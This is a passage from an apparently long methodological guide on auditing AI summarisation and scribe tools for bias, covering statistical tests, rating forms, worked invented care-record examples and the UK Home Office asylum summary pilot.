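When Xavier and colleagues read some of the models' errors, they found that the models often mistook neutral descriptions of severe illness for judgment, especially in long, detailed notes. Accounts of fractures and surgical complications set off false alarms, and so did even the mild phrase "controlled diabetes." A group with sicker patients would therefore seem to face more stigma. On Rickman's data, a judge with this fault might rate Gemma's summaries of men as more stigmatizing because they mentioned more illness, even though the omissions put women at a disadvantage.

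These were small models, and current ones may do much better. The auditor still has to compare the judge's answers with people's on a sample of the records in question. A few precautions help:

- **Define what to look for.** Huang and colleagues wrote short definitions of blame, doubt and maligning for a prompt that rewrites medical notes, and an auditor can reuse them. An audit of care records should add understatement: wording that makes a documented need sound milder, rarer or better managed than the source does.
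- **Ask for the exact words.** A judge that must quote the offending phrase is easier to check than one that gives only a score.
- **Hide the group.** Replacing names and pronouns with "the person" and "they" keeps the judge from responding to gender itself.
- **Use a different model.** A model that plays down women's needs when it writes may not notice when it reads the result.

### Sentiment scores

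Sentiment software rates how positive or negative a text sounds. Companies use it on product reviews, and it is appealing for an audit because it needs no list or labels. Rickman tested three sentiment scorers before using any on the summaries.

The test used the swapped sources, pairs of care records that differed only in gender. A sound scorer should have rated both records in a pair the same. One scorer, built on the language model DistilBERT, rated them differently, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap (the p-values were below 10⁻⁹⁰), so Rickman dropped that scorer. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, showed no significant difference.

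The reason for testing on the sources first is simple arithmetic. The gap that a scorer reports between summaries of men and summaries of women has two parts:

$$\text{reported gap} = C + R$$

*C* is the real difference in content, which the auditor wants to measure, and *R* is the scorer's response to words like "he" and "she." In the swapped sources *C* is zero, so any gap there is *R*. An audit should therefore run every measure on the swapped sources first, and drop or repair any that shows a gap. Subtracting *R* afterward is risky, because a short summary may use gendered words more or less densely than its source, which could change *R*.

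A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that *R* is negligible, since a small sample can hide a sizable *R*. The check is whether *R* could be large compared with the gap the audit is meant to detect. Word lists pass almost automatically, because the swap doesn't change the listed words. Classifiers, language models and human raters all need the check, because they can react to gender.

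Passing this check doesn't show that a scorer measures anything useful. Regard and SiEBERT barely agreed about the summaries, with a correlation of 0.09 between their scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. Neither was trained on care records. SiEBERT's training data included reviews and tweets, and Regard's came from a dataset for studying gender bias.

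The two scorers did agree that Gemma's summaries were more positive about women. This does not necessarily mean that Gemma favored women, because where care depends on need, a more negative summary can get a person more help. Sentiment scores can show that two sets of summaries differ, but the auditor has to read the summaries to learn which group is worse off.

### Shifts in tone between source and summary

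The same technique can show whether a tool changes the tone of its sources, whoever they are about. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined four models' summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86 percent of cases.

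Nearly all of these shifts were into or out of neutral. Summaries of interviews shifted the framing from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative, while summaries of reviews most often shifted it from positive to neutral. Complete reversals were rare. For every model, at most 2.2 percent of summaries changed the framing from negative to positive, and at most 1.8 percent changed it from positive to negative.

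Some of the apparent shifts may be labeling errors. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet, lists its faults and returns it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a person could easily call both negative, in which case the tone hasn't shifted. Each comparison needs two labels, so small error rates add up. If a labeler is right 90 percent of the time, and its errors on the source and the summary are unrelated, about 18 percent of pairs will appear to shift even when no summary has changed the tone. Anyone who uses this method should first measure how often the labeler is wrong.

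Alessa and colleagues also measured which part of a source the summary resembled most. In about 6 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third of the source than to the middle. Case records are worth checking for this pattern because people may wait until late in a long interview to mention something painful or embarrassing.

The study didn't cover case records, and product-review categories don't suit them. An auditor of care summaries could keep the method but label each text by whether the need sounds low, moderate or high.

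### A checklist of source facts

None of the measures so far deals directly with missing facts. In one of Rickman's pairs, Gemma wrote that a man needed reassessment after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck." The woman's summary mentioned only her "current situation" and "healthcare needs." Her summary contains no harsh words, and a sentiment scorer would probably rate it more positively than the man's.

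With a checklist, the auditor reads the source and writes down the facts that matter for the decision, before seeing any summary. Each summary then gets one of three marks for each fact: stated, weakened or missing. Here is a fuller invented record of the visit to Mrs. Hale:

> Mrs. Hale, 81, lives alone. Arthritis makes dressing painful, and it takes her 40 minutes. On one or two days a week she cannot do up buttons or lift a saucepan. She fell twice this winter and, after the second fall, lay on the floor for an hour. She has stopped bathing because she is afraid of slipping. Her daughter comes on Sundays and cooks for the week but will have to stop in May. Mrs. Hale sometimes forgets her evening tablets. On good days she walks to the corner shop. She enjoys crosswords.

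Suppose a tool summarizes this record and its male counterpart in about 60 words each:

> Mr. Hale, 81, lives alone. He fell twice this winter and lay on the floor for an hour after one of the falls. Dressing is painful and takes him 40 minutes. On one or two days a week he cannot do up buttons or lift a saucepan. He has stopped bathing for fear of slipping. His daughter cooks for the week but will stop in May.

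> Mrs. Hale, 81, lives alone and enjoys crosswords. Despite her arthritis, she dresses herself, and on good days she walks to the corner shop. She has had some falls and sometimes forgets her evening tablets. Her daughter visits every Sunday and cooks for the week. Overall, she is managing well at home with the support of her family.

| Fact in the source | Mr. Hale's summary | Mrs. Hale's summary |
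|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | Stated | Stated |
| Dressing is painful and takes 40 minutes | Stated | Weakened |
| Cannot manage buttons or saucepans one or two days a week | Stated | Missing |
| Fell twice this winter | Stated | Weakened |
| Lay on the floor for an hour | Stated | Missing |
| Has stopped bathing for fear of slipping | Stated | Missing |
| Daughter cooks for the week | Stated | Stated |
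| Daughter will have to stop in May | Stated | Missing |
| Sometimes forgets evening tablets | Missing | Stated |
| Walks to the shop on good days | Missing | Stated |

Mr. Hale's summary includes eight of the ten facts, and Mrs. Hale's includes four. The choice of facts is even more revealing. Eight of the ten suggest that the person needs more help, and two (the daughter's cooking and the walk to the shop) suggest less. Mr. Hale's summary includes seven of the facts that suggest more help and one that suggests less. Mrs. Hale's includes only two that suggest more help and both that suggest less.

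The checklist doesn't catch claims that the summary adds. The claim that Mrs. Hale is "managing well" appears only in the summary, so the auditor also has to check each statement in the summary against the source. Marking the checklist takes some judgment too. "Some falls" could count as stated if the rules require only a mention that the person has fallen, so the auditor should settle such questions in writing before scoring begins.

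Writing the lists takes time, but in a paired test the same list works for both versions of a record and every repeated run. A language model can do much of the matching, because judging whether a summary mentions two falls is easier than judging whether it is biased. People should check a sample of the model's judgments for each group.

### Human raters and the PDSQI-9

Researchers test every other measure against labels that people supply, but those people often disagree. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduces the PDSQI-9, a rating form for AI summaries of medical notes. Doctors use it to rate a summary on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness, mostly on five-point scales. The last item has two yes-or-no questions, on whether the original note contains stigmatizing language and whether the summary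 does.

The two answers together show what happened to the language:

| | Stigmatizing language in the summary | None in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Stigmatizing language in the original** | Kept | Removed |
| **None in the original** | Added | Absent |

An auditor who rates only the summaries can miss a serious difference. In this invented example, a tool summarizes 200 records from each of two groups:

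| | Kept | Removed | Added | Absent | Summaries with stigmatizing language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36 | 4 | 4 | 156 | 40 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 24 | 156 | 40 |

Both groups end up with 40 stigmatizing summaries. But the tool added stigmatizing language when summarizing 4 of the 160 clean originals in group A (2.5 percent) and 24 of the 180 in group B (13 percent). Most of group A's stigmatizing summaries therefore come from notes that already contained such language, while the tool introduced it in most of group B's. The table counts a summary as "kept" even if the tool removed one insult and added another. Marking individual phrases would reveal these replacements.

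Seven physicians tested the form in 779 evaluations. They all agreed about whether stigmatizing language was present for 87 percent of the summaries but only 61 percent of the original notes. Raters agree more easily when most texts contain no stigmatizing language, so the higher figure may partly reflect cleaner summaries. The main reliability score reported for the form, 0.867 out of 1, excludes this item. Disagreement about the originals also distorts the two-by-two table, because a rater who overlooks a phrase in the original but notices it in the summary will record it as added. Raters should therefore settle their answers for the original first.

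The form's thoroughness scale is too coarse to compare groups well. Any summary with more than one omission that could directly affect care gets the lowest score, so a summary with two such omissions scores the same as one with eight. Raters also agreed only moderately about thoroughness (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and they disagreed more when the notes were longer. A checklist gives raters a narrower question to answer.

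Rating is also slow. The physicians needed about ten minutes per evaluation, including reading the notes, so two raters would need about 133 hours in total to each rate 400 summaries. Most organizations will do better to have people rate a random sample and use those ratings to correct a faster measure. Human raters, like a language model doing the rating, shouldn't know the person's group, and a third rater should resolve disagreements.

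The choice of raters affects the result. Four people with clinical training who rated single words for Landi and colleagues agreed 80 percent of the time about whether a word was stigmatizing but only 48 percent of the time about whether it was praise. The low agreement on praise is a concern for care records, where understatement often looks like praise. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may read a phrase differently from patients. *From Context to Care*, a commentary on the study by Chen and colleagues, makes a similar point about caregivers and communities and argues for involving them in building these tools.

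For a care audit, the raters should include a manager who approves funding and people who have been assessed themselves. The manager knows which facts the rules require, while someone with arthritis may be quicker to notice that "dresses herself" doesn't mention that dressing takes her 40 painful minutes.

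## Telling bias from chance and judging its size

Any measure will show some difference between a tool's drafts about women and those about men, even if the tool ignores gender. The auditor has to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, then judge whether a real difference is big enough to matter. Statistical significance helps separate a real difference from chance, but it hardly helps in judging whether that difference matters.

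### Why the same record gives different drafts

The software usually picks each word at random, according to the model's probabilities. One early choice can change the rest of the draft. If a summary of Mrs. Hale's record happens to open with her arthritis, it may run out of space before it gets to her falls.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software pick the most likely word every time, but drafts can still differ. A supplier's computers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the makeup of the batch can change the order in which the computers add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can swap the ranking of two nearly tied words. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four small models on their own computer at temperature 0, three produced no contradictions. A model on a supplier's servers produced contradictions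 in 22 of 960 comparisons at the same setting.

The audit should use the same temperature as the live tool. Suppose that changing "Mrs." to "Mr." raises the probability that the model writes "unable" rather than "able" from 49 to 51 percent. At temperature 0, the model would switch from always writing "able" to always writing "unable," while a tool that samples words according to their probabilities would write "unable" only slightly more often.

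### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much a model's outputs differ when the auditor runs the identical input again. To measure it, the auditor chooses a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the draft mentions a fall, and runs one record *R* times. If *k* of the drafts have the feature, the share of pairs of drafts that disagree is

$$\frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If eight of ten drafts mention Mrs. Hale's falls, 16 of the 45 possible pairs of drafts, or 36 percent, differ on that feature. The average of this rate over all the test records is the feature's noise floor.

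The 8.7 percent floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues reported came from ten runs on each of 16 invented patients, with six yes-or-no decisions per patient. The rate varied widely by decision. The system's answers differed in 2.2 percent of comparisons about intensive care, but in 17.9 percent about whether to urge caution with addictive drugs. The system had no criteria for the second decision, so the question may have been too vague. An auditor who asks whether a summary "sounds negative" could have the same problem.

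The floors of the six models in the study ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its floor. An early estimate from only four patients put the first model's floor at 13.6 percent instead of 8.7. A council therefore has to measure its own tool, one feature at a time, on more than a few records.

It is tempting to compare how often drafts disagree when the gender changes with how often they disagree when nothing changes. But this comparison barely registers a real bias. For a yes-or-no feature,

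$$\text{expected disagreement} = \text{noise floor} + \delta^2$$

where *δ* is the gap between the two probabilities and the floor is the average for the two versions. Say the tool mentions falls in 80 percent of drafts about Mr. Hale and 70 percent of drafts about Mrs. Hale. Two drafts about him disagree 32 percent of the time and two about her 42 percent, which averages 37. One of each disagrees 38 percent of the time. A ten-point gap, which could affect a lot of people, has added one point.

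It is still worth measuring how often decisions change when the same input is rerun, because this stops an auditor from mistaking ordinary variation for bias. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues changed a one-line description of the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, and 6 of 24 decisions changed, compared with 5 when they reran the original description. They later found that someone had reworded one of the prompts for the original version, which made even this comparison unreliable. They now recommend using identical prompts and running the versions in random order, so that an unannounced update by the supplier can't affect only one group.

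### McNemar's test

Counting disagreements ignores their direction, and direction is the evidence of bias. In this invented audit, a tool summarizes 600 pairs of records once each, and the auditor notes whether each summary mentions an inability to cope:

| | Woman's summary mentions it | Woman's summary doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's summary mentions it** | 180 | 46 |
| **Man's summary doesn't** | 26 | 348 |

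If gender makes no difference, both drafts of a record have the same probability *p* of mentioning it. The chance that only the man's draft mentions it is then *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the chance that only the woman's does. This is true of every record, whatever its *p*, so the 72 disagreements should behave like 72 tosses of a fair coin and split roughly 36 to 36.

McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

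$$\frac{(46 - 26)^2}{46 + 26} = \frac{400}{72} = 5.6$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 2 times in 100, a p-value of about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that gender affects the drafts.

The test doesn't use the 528 pairs that agree, but the size of the gap depends on them. The tool mentions an inability to cope in 20 more of the men's summaries than the women's, which is a gap of 3.3 percentage points across 600 pairs (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 6.1). If the same 46 and 26 disagreeing pairs had come from a total of 6,000, the p-value would be the same but the gap would be a third of a percentage point.

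One draft of each version is enough for McNemar's test, so an auditor with a fixed budget should usually add records before adding runs. Repeated runs are needed to find which records the tool treats differently, and they can reveal a problem that the test misses. For example, if a tool plays down the needs of women who live alone and exaggerates those of women who live with family, the two effects can cancel out in the test.

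With several runs of each version, the auditor can average the difference for each record and use a permutation test, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* does. A program randomly flips the signs of the records' differences many thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. Extra runs can't replace extra records. With six of the audit's cases, only 64 patterns of signs were possible, so the p-value couldn't fall below 2/64, or about 0.03, however many times the models answered.

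### Thousands of words at once

An auditor who compares the frequency of 2,000 words and calls every p-value below 0.05 a finding will get about 100 findings from a tool with no bias. Some of those words will look meaningful, and the auditor can easily invent an explanation for them afterward.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of false findings. The auditor ranks the words from the smallest p-value to the largest and compares each p-value with a threshold that rises down the list. With 2,000 words and a target of 5 percent, the first threshold is 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025, the second is twice that, and the fortieth is 0.001. The auditor finds the last word whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then keeps that word and every word above it. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the words kept should be false findings.

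For the few measures that the audit plan names in advance, Holm's method is a better choice because it limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Each added measure lowers the first threshold, which is a good reason to plan few. The result for inability to cope, with a p-value of about 0.02, is significant if it was the audit's only planned measure. If it had the smallest p-value of three, it would miss the threshold of 0.017.

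The pain management audit shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change the result. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations and varied the patient's race and sex, sometimes by stating them and sometimes through a name. Of its 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Six remained significant when Holm's method was applied separately to each set of seven comparisons for one outcome in one configuration. In all six, the model rated pain higher or offered opioids more often for a Black patient than for the white man.

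Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt, by a median of half a percentage point. Because the formula above squares a gap, that figure alone would be weak evidence that bias is small. For pain ratings, the direct comparisons are stronger evidence, since every difference was small. But these models were giving short answers to set questions, not writing summaries.

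Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but this pattern came from a single name. The average difference was 0.13 points out of 10 against the reference name, Greg Baker, but 0.01 against the other white man's name, Todd Walsh. No statistical correction would fix this, because the problem was the choice of names.

### Records by the same author

Standard tests treat each record as a separate piece of evidence, but records by the same social worker resemble each other. If 20 social workers wrote 30 notes each, the 600 notes contain less information than 600 notes by 600 people. The usual adjustment divides the number of notes by

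$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of notes per author and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between authors. If *ρ* is only 0.05, the divisor is 2.45 and the 600 notes are worth about 245.

This matters most when an audit compares different people's records, since one harsh writer with mostly male clients could create a gender gap. In a paired test, the author's style is the same on both sides. But pairs from the same author may not be fully independent, because a tool might soften women's needs mainly in the notes of workers who favor words like "manages." In both cases, the auditor can calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole authors instead of single notes. The auditor should also keep drafts of the same record together when resampling.

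### Phrases too rare to test

Correction protects against false alarms, but it hides serious faults that seldom occur. BART, one of the models in Rickman's audit, used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. Even if each of the 17 uses came from a different person's record, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 14 times in 100. The same ratio would need about 23 uses to be significant in an ordinary test, and about 105 to meet the first threshold in a search through 2,000 words.

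If only five pairs differ in whether a phrase appears, the result can't reach significance. Even if the phrase appeared in the version about a woman all five times, the p-value would be 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

An auditor can deal with rare phrases in several ways:

- **Group them in advance.** "Unwise," "refuses" and "won't engage" all put the problem down to the person's choices. A count of the whole group may be large enough to test.
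- **Rerun the records where they appeared.** Fifty new drafts of each version would show whether the tool reliably blames the woman and not the man. The original drafts shouldn't count in this test, because the auditor picked the record on account of them.
- **Report them anyway.** A short list of the most damaging sentences, each beside its source, lets the organization fix a fault without waiting for proof that it affects one group more.

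### The Home Office's asylum pilot

The British government has tested an AI summary tool on real asylum decisions, but the trial was too small to detect most of the harm the tool might have caused. The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and each pilot had a comparison group of 15. Across both pilots, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The department chose the two participating offices because they were available, and the evaluation doesn't describe any random assignment.

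Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average. But technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with an expert check, and its results don't show what happens when caseworkers receive those summaries too.

In the pilot's survey, 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six of the 26 people who replied. Only 42 percent thought the summaries gave the right amount of information, though 77 percent said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each fact came from. Some caseworkers said they saved less time as a result.

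The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers spot-checked decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions, but the evaluation doesn't report the proportions or how many decisions they checked. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this isn't strong evidence, because people often can't tell what influenced them. For the most common nationality, outcomes didn't differ significantly between the two groups. According to the evaluation, the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

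Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. The smallest difference in grant rates that the pilot had an 80 percent chance of detecting, assuming that caseworkers grant half of all claims, is

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{334} + \frac{0.25}{95}} = 0.16$$

or about 16 percentage points. The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5. The 2.8 adds 1.96, for significance at the 5 percent level, to 0.84, for 80 percent power. Smaller groups make the limit much worse:

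| What the pilot could compare | Smallest gap it could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| All cases, with and without the tool | 16 points |
| Women's cases only, if women were half of each group | 23 points |
| One nationality, if it was a fifth of each group | 36 points |
| Whether the tool affected women and men differently | 33 points |

Only the last row concerns bias. If the tool had cut women's grant rate from 50 to 40 percent, even an analysis of women's cases alone would have had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the drop. These figures are optimistic because each caseworker decided several cases. If differences between caseworkers accounted for a tenth of the variation, the 16 points would become about 18.

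Detecting a five-point change in the overall grant rate would take about 1,600 cases in each group, and detecting a five-point difference between the tool's effects on women and on men would take about 6,300. The Home Office could have reached those numbers by giving the tool to randomly chosen caseworkers first and to everyone else a few months later.

### The national rollout and the legal dispute

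Instead, the department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. A week before the launch, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Asylum*, the minister then responsible cited the pilot as the evidence on error rates and said that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had agreed the methods (Norris, 2026). In a second answer on April 28, Norris (2026) reported that the tool had become operational the day before and that the arrangements for evaluating it were still "being set out." The pilot's recommendations had included continuous monitoring from the early stages of any rollout.

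Specialists at the Home Office have since checked 203 live summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 of those failed. Open Rights Group, the campaign group that obtained most of the government's answers, uses both results in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) to argue that the tool makes more errors in live use than in the pilot.

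That is probably right, though the two checks used different standards. The pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In the live check, a summary fails if it is no use for getting to know a case or scores badly for consistency. The checkers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that doesn't make it fail. The newer standard seems more lenient about omissions, which makes the higher failure rate more worrying. An audit of bias should be stricter about omissions, since they were a large part of the harm in Gemma's summaries of women.

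*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the immigration law network EIN, repeats the criticism that the 203 summaries were only about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. That percentage matters little for estimating the overall failure rate. A random sample of 203 would put the rate between about 16 and 28 percent whether it came from 7,000 cases or 70,000. But the sample is far too small for comparing groups. Even if half the summaries were about women, it could reliably detect only a gap in failure rates of about 16 points or more.

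EIN also reports that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Other changes over the year may explain the drop, and because every caseworker now uses the tool, there is no comparison group for testing whether it slowed them down.

Three barristers had questioned the legality of the tools a month before the rollout, in Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers conclude that failing to tell applicants about the AI is probably unlawful, and that fairness requires letting applicants see the summaries. They also argue that the department has a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, effect on decisions and risk of discrimination before relying on them. A campaign group commissioned the opinion,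 and it is not a court ruling. If the department has this duty, though, a pilot that could have missed a 20-point effect on one group would be weak evidence that the department had met it.

The Home Office mainly replies that the tool only assists caseworkers, who must read all the evidence and make the decision themselves. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes came out of the time spent on the transcript, so the summary must partly replace reading it. Caseworkers might also read a transcript faster because they know from the summary what to expect, and the pilot can't distinguish the two explanations. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript.

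The Home Office says in its evaluation that internal assessments show compliance with the public sector equality duty. Alsherif and Deen point out that the department hasn't published these assessments. It has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are still in early use. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the department had promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for the next year's inspections.

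### Showing that a difference is small enough

A test that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. To show that any bias is negligible, the auditor has to decide before the test how small a gap must be to not matter. Statisticians call this threshold the equivalence margin.

The margin should depend on how a difference would affect people, not on how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose a council assesses 1,000 women a year and its tool mentions an inability to cope 3 percentage points less often for women than for men. About 30 women a year would lose that fact from their summaries. If losing it changes one funding decision in five, six women would get the wrong amount of care. The council may decide that six is too many and choose a margin of 2 points or 1 point. People who receive care should have a say in the choice, and the supplier shouldn't make it.

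Each important fact needs its own margin, and the tool passes on that fact if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. (The interval is 90 percent because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction.) These invented results all use a margin of 3 points:

| Pairs tested | Only the man's summary mentions it | Only the woman's | Gap in points (90 percent interval) | Conclusion |
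|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 46 | 26 | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.6) | Biased, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 600 | 41 | 31 | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.0) | Undecided |
| 600 | 36 | 36 | 0 (−2.3 to 2.3) | Passes |
| 6,000 | 405 | 315 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) | Biased, but by less than the margin |

With a margin of 2 points, the tool in the third row would not pass, even though its summaries split exactly evenly. An unbiased tool with the same random variation would have to be tested on about 2,600 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of passing. A supplier that tests a few hundred pairs and reports no significant bias has usually given much weaker evidence than a pass would.

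The pain management audit reports margins as well as p-values. Its main margin for pain ratings was one point on a ten-point scale, which it calls generous, and every difference fell within it. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, every difference also fell within about a quarter of a point. The opioid results were much less conclusive. The first study, with six cases, couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so the audit was right to describe that result as no detected difference rather than proof of fairness.

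## Following wording from source to signed record and beyond

Suppose Mrs. Hale's signed care assessment contains the sentence "She refuses to bathe." It makes her sound stubborn, and she may want to know whether the software or the social worker chose the word "refuses." To find out, an auditor lines up every version of the statement, starting with the recording. Here is an invented trail:

| Stage | Text | What changed |
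|---|---|---|
| Recording | "I won't have a bath on my own now. I'm scared of slipping." | |
| Transcript | "I won't have a bath on my own now. I'm scared of sleeping." | Speech recognition got a word wrong |
| Draft | "She will not bathe." | The model dropped "on my own" and the reason |
| Signed record | "She refuses to bathe." | The social worker replaced "will not" with "refuses" |
| Next year's summary | "History of refusing personal care." | A second model turned one statement into a pattern |

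The social worker chose "refuses," but the draft had already left out the woman's fear of slipping, which would have shown a manager that she needs help. The model dropped the reason, possibly because the transcript read "scared of sleeping," which makes no sense in an answer about baths. The auditor can check by changing "sleeping" to "slipping" in the transcript and running the model again several times. If most of the new drafts mention the fear, speech recognition caused the omission. If they still leave it out, the model did.

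A transcript can also get every word right but attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a clinician's question may end up in the note as the patient's statement. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some users complained that a scribe had attributed a caregiver's statements to the patient, or the patient's to a caregiver. If Mrs. Hale's daughter calls her mother stubborn and the draft presents this as the social worker's view, a relative's complaint will read as a professional judgment.

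The model may cause fewer omissions than one would expect. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) used an AI auditor to find out why facts were missing from draft notes for 3,000 primary care visits. The model had dropped something that was in the transcript in only 14.9 percent of cases. But the study took its list of expected facts from patients' health records, which can include things the doctor knew but never said aloud.

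For thousands of notes, the auditor needs software that matches sentences. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a program at the University of California, Irvine, for *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a study of words like "likely" and "possible." The program scored how similar each draft sentence was to each signed one. Pairs that scored 97 or more counted as unchanged, and pairs from 75 up to 97 counted as edited. Unmatched draft sentences counted as deleted, and unmatched signed sentences as inserted. For edited pairs, the program also listed the words that differed.

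In 62,811 note sections, the program found 52,542 edited sentences, 216,199 deleted ones and 165,939 inserted ones. Some of the deletions and insertions are probably heavily rewritten sentences that the program didn't match. If the social worker had changed "She will not bathe" to "She has turned down all help with washing," the program might not have matched the two sentences, and the auditor would have missed the change in tone. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of unmatched sentences side by side.

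The comparison shows what an editor changed but not why. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) labels each edit with the clinician's apparent intent and a judgment about whether most clinicians would have made the same change. Similar labels would help a council tell one social worker's habit from a practice shared by the whole team.

### From speech to transcript to note

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes. Four of them produced transcripts, with an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. Of those errors, 19.5 percent reached the note, or roughly three per visit. These measurements only partly support the argument in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) that the quality of the transcript effectively determines the quality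 of the note.

Two of the scribes made about 21 transcript errors per visit, compared with about 6 for the other two. Yet their notes omitted or misreported only slightly more of the key facts, about 23 percent compared with 20. Omissions made up 76 percent of all the errors in the notes, and many must have happened after transcription. A supplier that advertises accurate transcripts therefore hasn't shown that its notes are complete. A few notes also contained invented remarks about a patient's memory or whether they took their medication, which could make a reader doubt the patient.

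Most of the evidence on accents and dialects covers speech recognition alone, such as the finding that it made twice as many errors for Black speakers. If a scribe made 14 serious transcript errors for one patient and 28 for another, and a fifth of them reached the note in both cases, the first note would contain about three errors and the second about six. But the share that reaches the note might also differ, because a model may be worse at guessing the right word when the surrounding words are also garbled. An auditor should measure both the transcript errors and the share that reaches the note for each group.

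*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on visits interpreted between Spanish and English, with 20 scripted interpreting mistakes, ten in the patient's speech and ten in the clinician's. One scribe carried over eight of the mistakes in the patient's speech but only three of those in the clinician's, and the other carried over ten and two. In one visit the interpreter left out that the patient didn't hear well, and a scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems." The study had only the final notes, not transcripts, so it couldn't determine whether speech recognition had failed on the Spanish or the model had ignored it in favor of the English.

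In 2026 the US Veterans Health Administration published a larger comparison of AI scribes with people. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written. HealthDay (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. The largest gap was for a patient with low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The AI scribes were furthest behind on thoroughness, one of the ten qualities scored.

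According to NEJM Clinician, people spoke with accents in two of the visits, one had background noise, and both speakers wore masks in one. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes had particular trouble with noise and masks. The study can't isolate the effect of an accent, because the visits also differed in the patient's illness and in what people said. It didn't measure bias either, though the more a scribe leaves out, the more its omissions can differ between groups.

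The human note-takers had a recording and a single task, so they may have written better notes than they would in a busy clinic. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with clinicians' ordinary notes from the same appointments, and the AI notes scored slightly higher (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40). That comparison had only 18 pairs, but it used the kind of notes the tool replaces.

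### What changed between draft and signature at Irvine

The largest study of how people edit AI drafts comes from the same Irvine clinics as the hedging research. Zhou and colleagues collected 98,331 pairs of draft and signed note sections from outpatient clinics that tried scribes from two suppliers between late 2023 and mid-2025. They excluded 32,034 pairs in which the signed section was empty, which left 66,297. They searched both versions for the 251 terms on their list of stigmatizing language.

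| | Listed term in the signed section | No listed term in the signed section |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed term in the draft** | 11,836 | 2,371 |
| **No listed term in the draft** | 4,074 | 48,016 |

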